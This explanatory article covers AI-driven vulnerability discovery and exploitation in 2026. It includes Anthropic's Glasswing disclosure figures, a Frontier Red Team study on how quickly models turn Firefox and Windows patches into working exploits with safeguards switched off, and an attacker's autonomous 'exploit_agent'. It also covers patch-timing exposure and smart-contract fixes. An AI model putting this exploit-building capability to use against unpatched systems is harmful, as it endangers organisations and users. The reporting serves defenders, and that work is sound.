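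*The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, an opinion piece on Built In, blames slow patching on release windows, supplier contracts and quarterly reviews, none of which a better AI model removes.

### What happened to the flaws that Glasswing found?

Project Glasswing shows how far discovery has outpaced the later stages. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

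Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical in severity. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be rated high or critical. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard of its open-source findings, last updated on 2 November. The table compares the dashboard's latest figures with those from May. Two of the May figures come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a mailing list post that quoted the dashboard at the time. Every row covers all severity levels.

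| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, but the number waiting for a fix had tripled. The backlog may look somewhat worse than it is, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others had only just received their reports.

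Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the flaw is fixed, and someone else may find it too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

Garrity also raised doubts about Anthropic's numbers. About five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but he found only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but Anthropic has since corrected some of its numbers itself. It lowered three totals in November after discovering that many reported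 flaws were duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

The delay comes largely from a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches and were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Anthropic has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at their request. Skipping the check gets reports out sooner but leaves more of the checking to the maintainers.

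Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

Sending a patch with the report may also help. The security firm Trail of Bits does this in a separate open-source project, which lists 2,036 reported bugs and 466 accepted fixes. That is 23%, nearly twice Anthropic's share, although the two projects cover different software and may count bugs differently.

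### Can a model turn a fix into an exploit?

On 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a test of how quickly AI models can turn published fixes into exploits. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't patched.

The first part covered 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Six models received each patch, along with copies of the engine from before and after it. They had no internet access and couldn't see the confidential bug report. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. To show it had found the right flaw, it first had to crash the old version without crashing the patched one. It then had to write an exploit that could read a file the engine shouldn't be able to reach.

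The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. It was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash the Firefox engine | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Exploit the Firefox engine | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
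| Crash Windows | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, and only Mythos Preview took full control of Windows. When the researchers gave the best three models 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each, and SecurityWeek reports that the model finished them within 18 hours.

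Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those and took full control through one of the "unlikely" ones. A company that delays patches based on these ratings may therefore leave itself open to attack.

### Could one person do this in an afternoon?

Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that one person without special expertise can now write exploits for the flaws fixed in a month's patches in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

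The model exploited eight of the 21 Windows flaws, which came from two months of patches. At that rate, it would produce about four exploits from a month's patches of this kind for roughly $8,000, and the work would take most of a day instead of an afternoon.

The claim about expertise is the least certain. Specialists built the test system, which gave the model a suitable machine to attack and feedback on whether each attempt had worked. They also ran about two hours of analysis on the Windows files beforehand. The system was deliberately simple, so an amateur might be able to build something similar with a model's help, but the study did not test this.

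The researchers also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. When Fable 5 went on sale the next day, an attacker would have had to get past its filters or use a weaker model.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox exploits attacked the engine without the browser's other defences in place. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

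Even so, a day is far less than defenders used to have. WannaCry, a computer worm that spread worldwide in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Anthropic tested only its own models, but events in August support its claim about how quickly models can produce exploits. After two flaws in PaperCut's print servers became public, the security firm Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). These were experts, so the case doesn't support Anthropic's claim about amateurs.

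### How many days of exposure remain?

If a company installs updates once a month and a vendor publishes a fix just after an update day, the company installs the fix 30 days later. The company is exposed from when somebody has a working exploit until it installs the fix. The table shows how many days that exposure lasts for different speeds of attackers and defenders.

| Company installs the fix after | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 14 days | Exploit ready after 12 hours |
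| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 0 | 16 | 29.5 |
| 11 days | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Monthly patching was good enough when attackers took a month to build an exploit. If they take 12 hours, a company that patches monthly is exposed for 29.5 days. Installing the fix within a week cuts that by 78% but still leaves the company exposed for 6.5 days.

The 7 and 11 days are realistic for a well-run company. According to Xiao and colleagues, Microsoft's automatic service for businesses takes 7 days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

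Once exploits take only hours, further speedups from AI make little difference. If attackers needed one hour instead of 12, each figure in the last column would rise by less than half a day. Those figures depend almost entirely on how quickly the company acts.

Users of open-source software can be exposed to attack before they have an update to install. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix appears in the source code before it reaches users. The median wait in the study was 19 days. If an exploit was ready 12 hours after the fix appeared, even someone who updated on release day would have been exposed for 18.5 days. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which cuts the wait to about a week at most if each fix goes into the next update.

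Hospitals and factories often run equipment that they can't patch on any of these schedules, because they can update it only during fixed maintenance periods or when the manufacturer allows it. For such equipment, and for flaws that have no patch yet, Anthropic recommends protections that don't depend on patching, such as stricter default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. In the longer run, developers can reduce the number of flaws by moving important code to programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

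### What did attackers do in the second half of 2026?

Attackers were using the PaperCut flaws in late August, before the flaws became public. Four days after the disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, believes the attackers used language models to write their exploits. In one case they gained control of an organisation's whole network within minutes of getting in.

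The PHP flaws followed in October. PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, the security startup Calif wrote working exploits with the help of AI and reported them. As with the Windows flaws that Microsoft rated "unlikely", the earlier judgement about what attackers could do was out of date.

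Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that the first attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass attempts began soon after the patches came out. Even a company that installed the fix immediately was therefore exposed to attack for four days. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, but Whittaker wrote at the end of October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

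The closest real-world match to Anthropic's study came in November. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group found on an attacker's exposed server. The system watches popular web applications for patches, works out what flaw each patch fixes, then writes and runs an exploit without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had not seen attackers use any fully automated system of this kind.

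The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Riley doesn't identify the models, beyond saying that they included several leading ones and some that ran on the attacker's own machines, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 was among them. The system's settings included a note with the word "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying the system out.

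Other groups have adapted free tools made for authorised security testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other targets since at least August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google thinks such tools currently trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

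Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that had no fix yet) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Many AI-written exploits don't work, so attackers can't rely on everything a model produces, but defenders still lose time sorting through them.

### Did hurried patching cause the November outages?

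A company that skips some testing to install patches quickly may break its own systems. A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk, but officials linked only one of them to security patches.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main cases:

- **11 November:** Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer.
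- **13 November:** A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.
- **16 November:** A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- **17 November:** Apple had an outage after an internal update, Marriott had trouble with its website and app, and the NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified information.

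The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between these outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

The NSA was the exception. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed October's PHP alert. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources giving the same cause. The NSA said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since patching is a routine part of maintenance.

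The outage was disruptive but short. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day, though a source told Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*) that classified national security work continued unimpeded. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

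People found the PHP bugs, and AI helped to show that they were dangerous. The outage came 27 days after the patches, so if the NSA was installing them for the first time that day, it was closer to a monthly schedule than to a rush. A hurried fix for a flaw found by AI is therefore too simple an explanation for the outage.

Pressure to patch is still growing. Also on 17 November, US cybersecurity authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. Calif had found this flaw with the help of AI too.

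### Why can't developers just patch a smart contract?

Once a smart contract is on the blockchain, its code normally can't change. This reassures users that nobody can alter the rules after they deposit money, but it also prevents anyone from fixing mistakes.

Contracts that developers can update usually come in two parts. Users deal with the first contract, which holds the funds but takes its rules from the second. To fix a flaw, the developers publish a corrected second contract and point the first one to it. This **upgrade** protects every user at once, because they all use the same copy of the program and have nothing to install, but it doesn't fix any forks.

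Many protocols also have a timelock, a delay that lets users leave before a change they dislike takes effect. In an emergency, the delay also gives attackers time to find the flaw by studying the fix, and then exploit it. If the timelock lasts 48 hours and an attacker needs 12 hours to work out the flaw from the new code, the funds are exposed for the remaining 36 hours.

Developers can avoid this by first using a **pause**, if the contract has one. Someone with the right key tells the contract to refuse some or all transactions until the upgrade is ready. A long pause can do harm too if it stops users from withdrawing. The pause also has to come before the theft or very early in it, because an attack can be over in a single transaction.

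If the developers can neither upgrade nor pause, their remaining option is to move the funds. They can ask users to withdraw, but a public warning also alerts thieves, and some users won't see it in time. Sometimes a white-hat hacker can use the flaw to take the money first and then return it, as happened with one of the flaws from the 2025 scan of live contracts. Such rescues are risky because automated traders watch for profitable pending transactions and may copy the rescue to take the money themselves.

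Upgrades and pauses both depend on keys, which thieves can steal and dishonest developers can abuse, as Fisclend's developers did. A protocol can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve an upgrade while letting any one of them trigger a pause. A thief with a single key could then only stop the service for a while.
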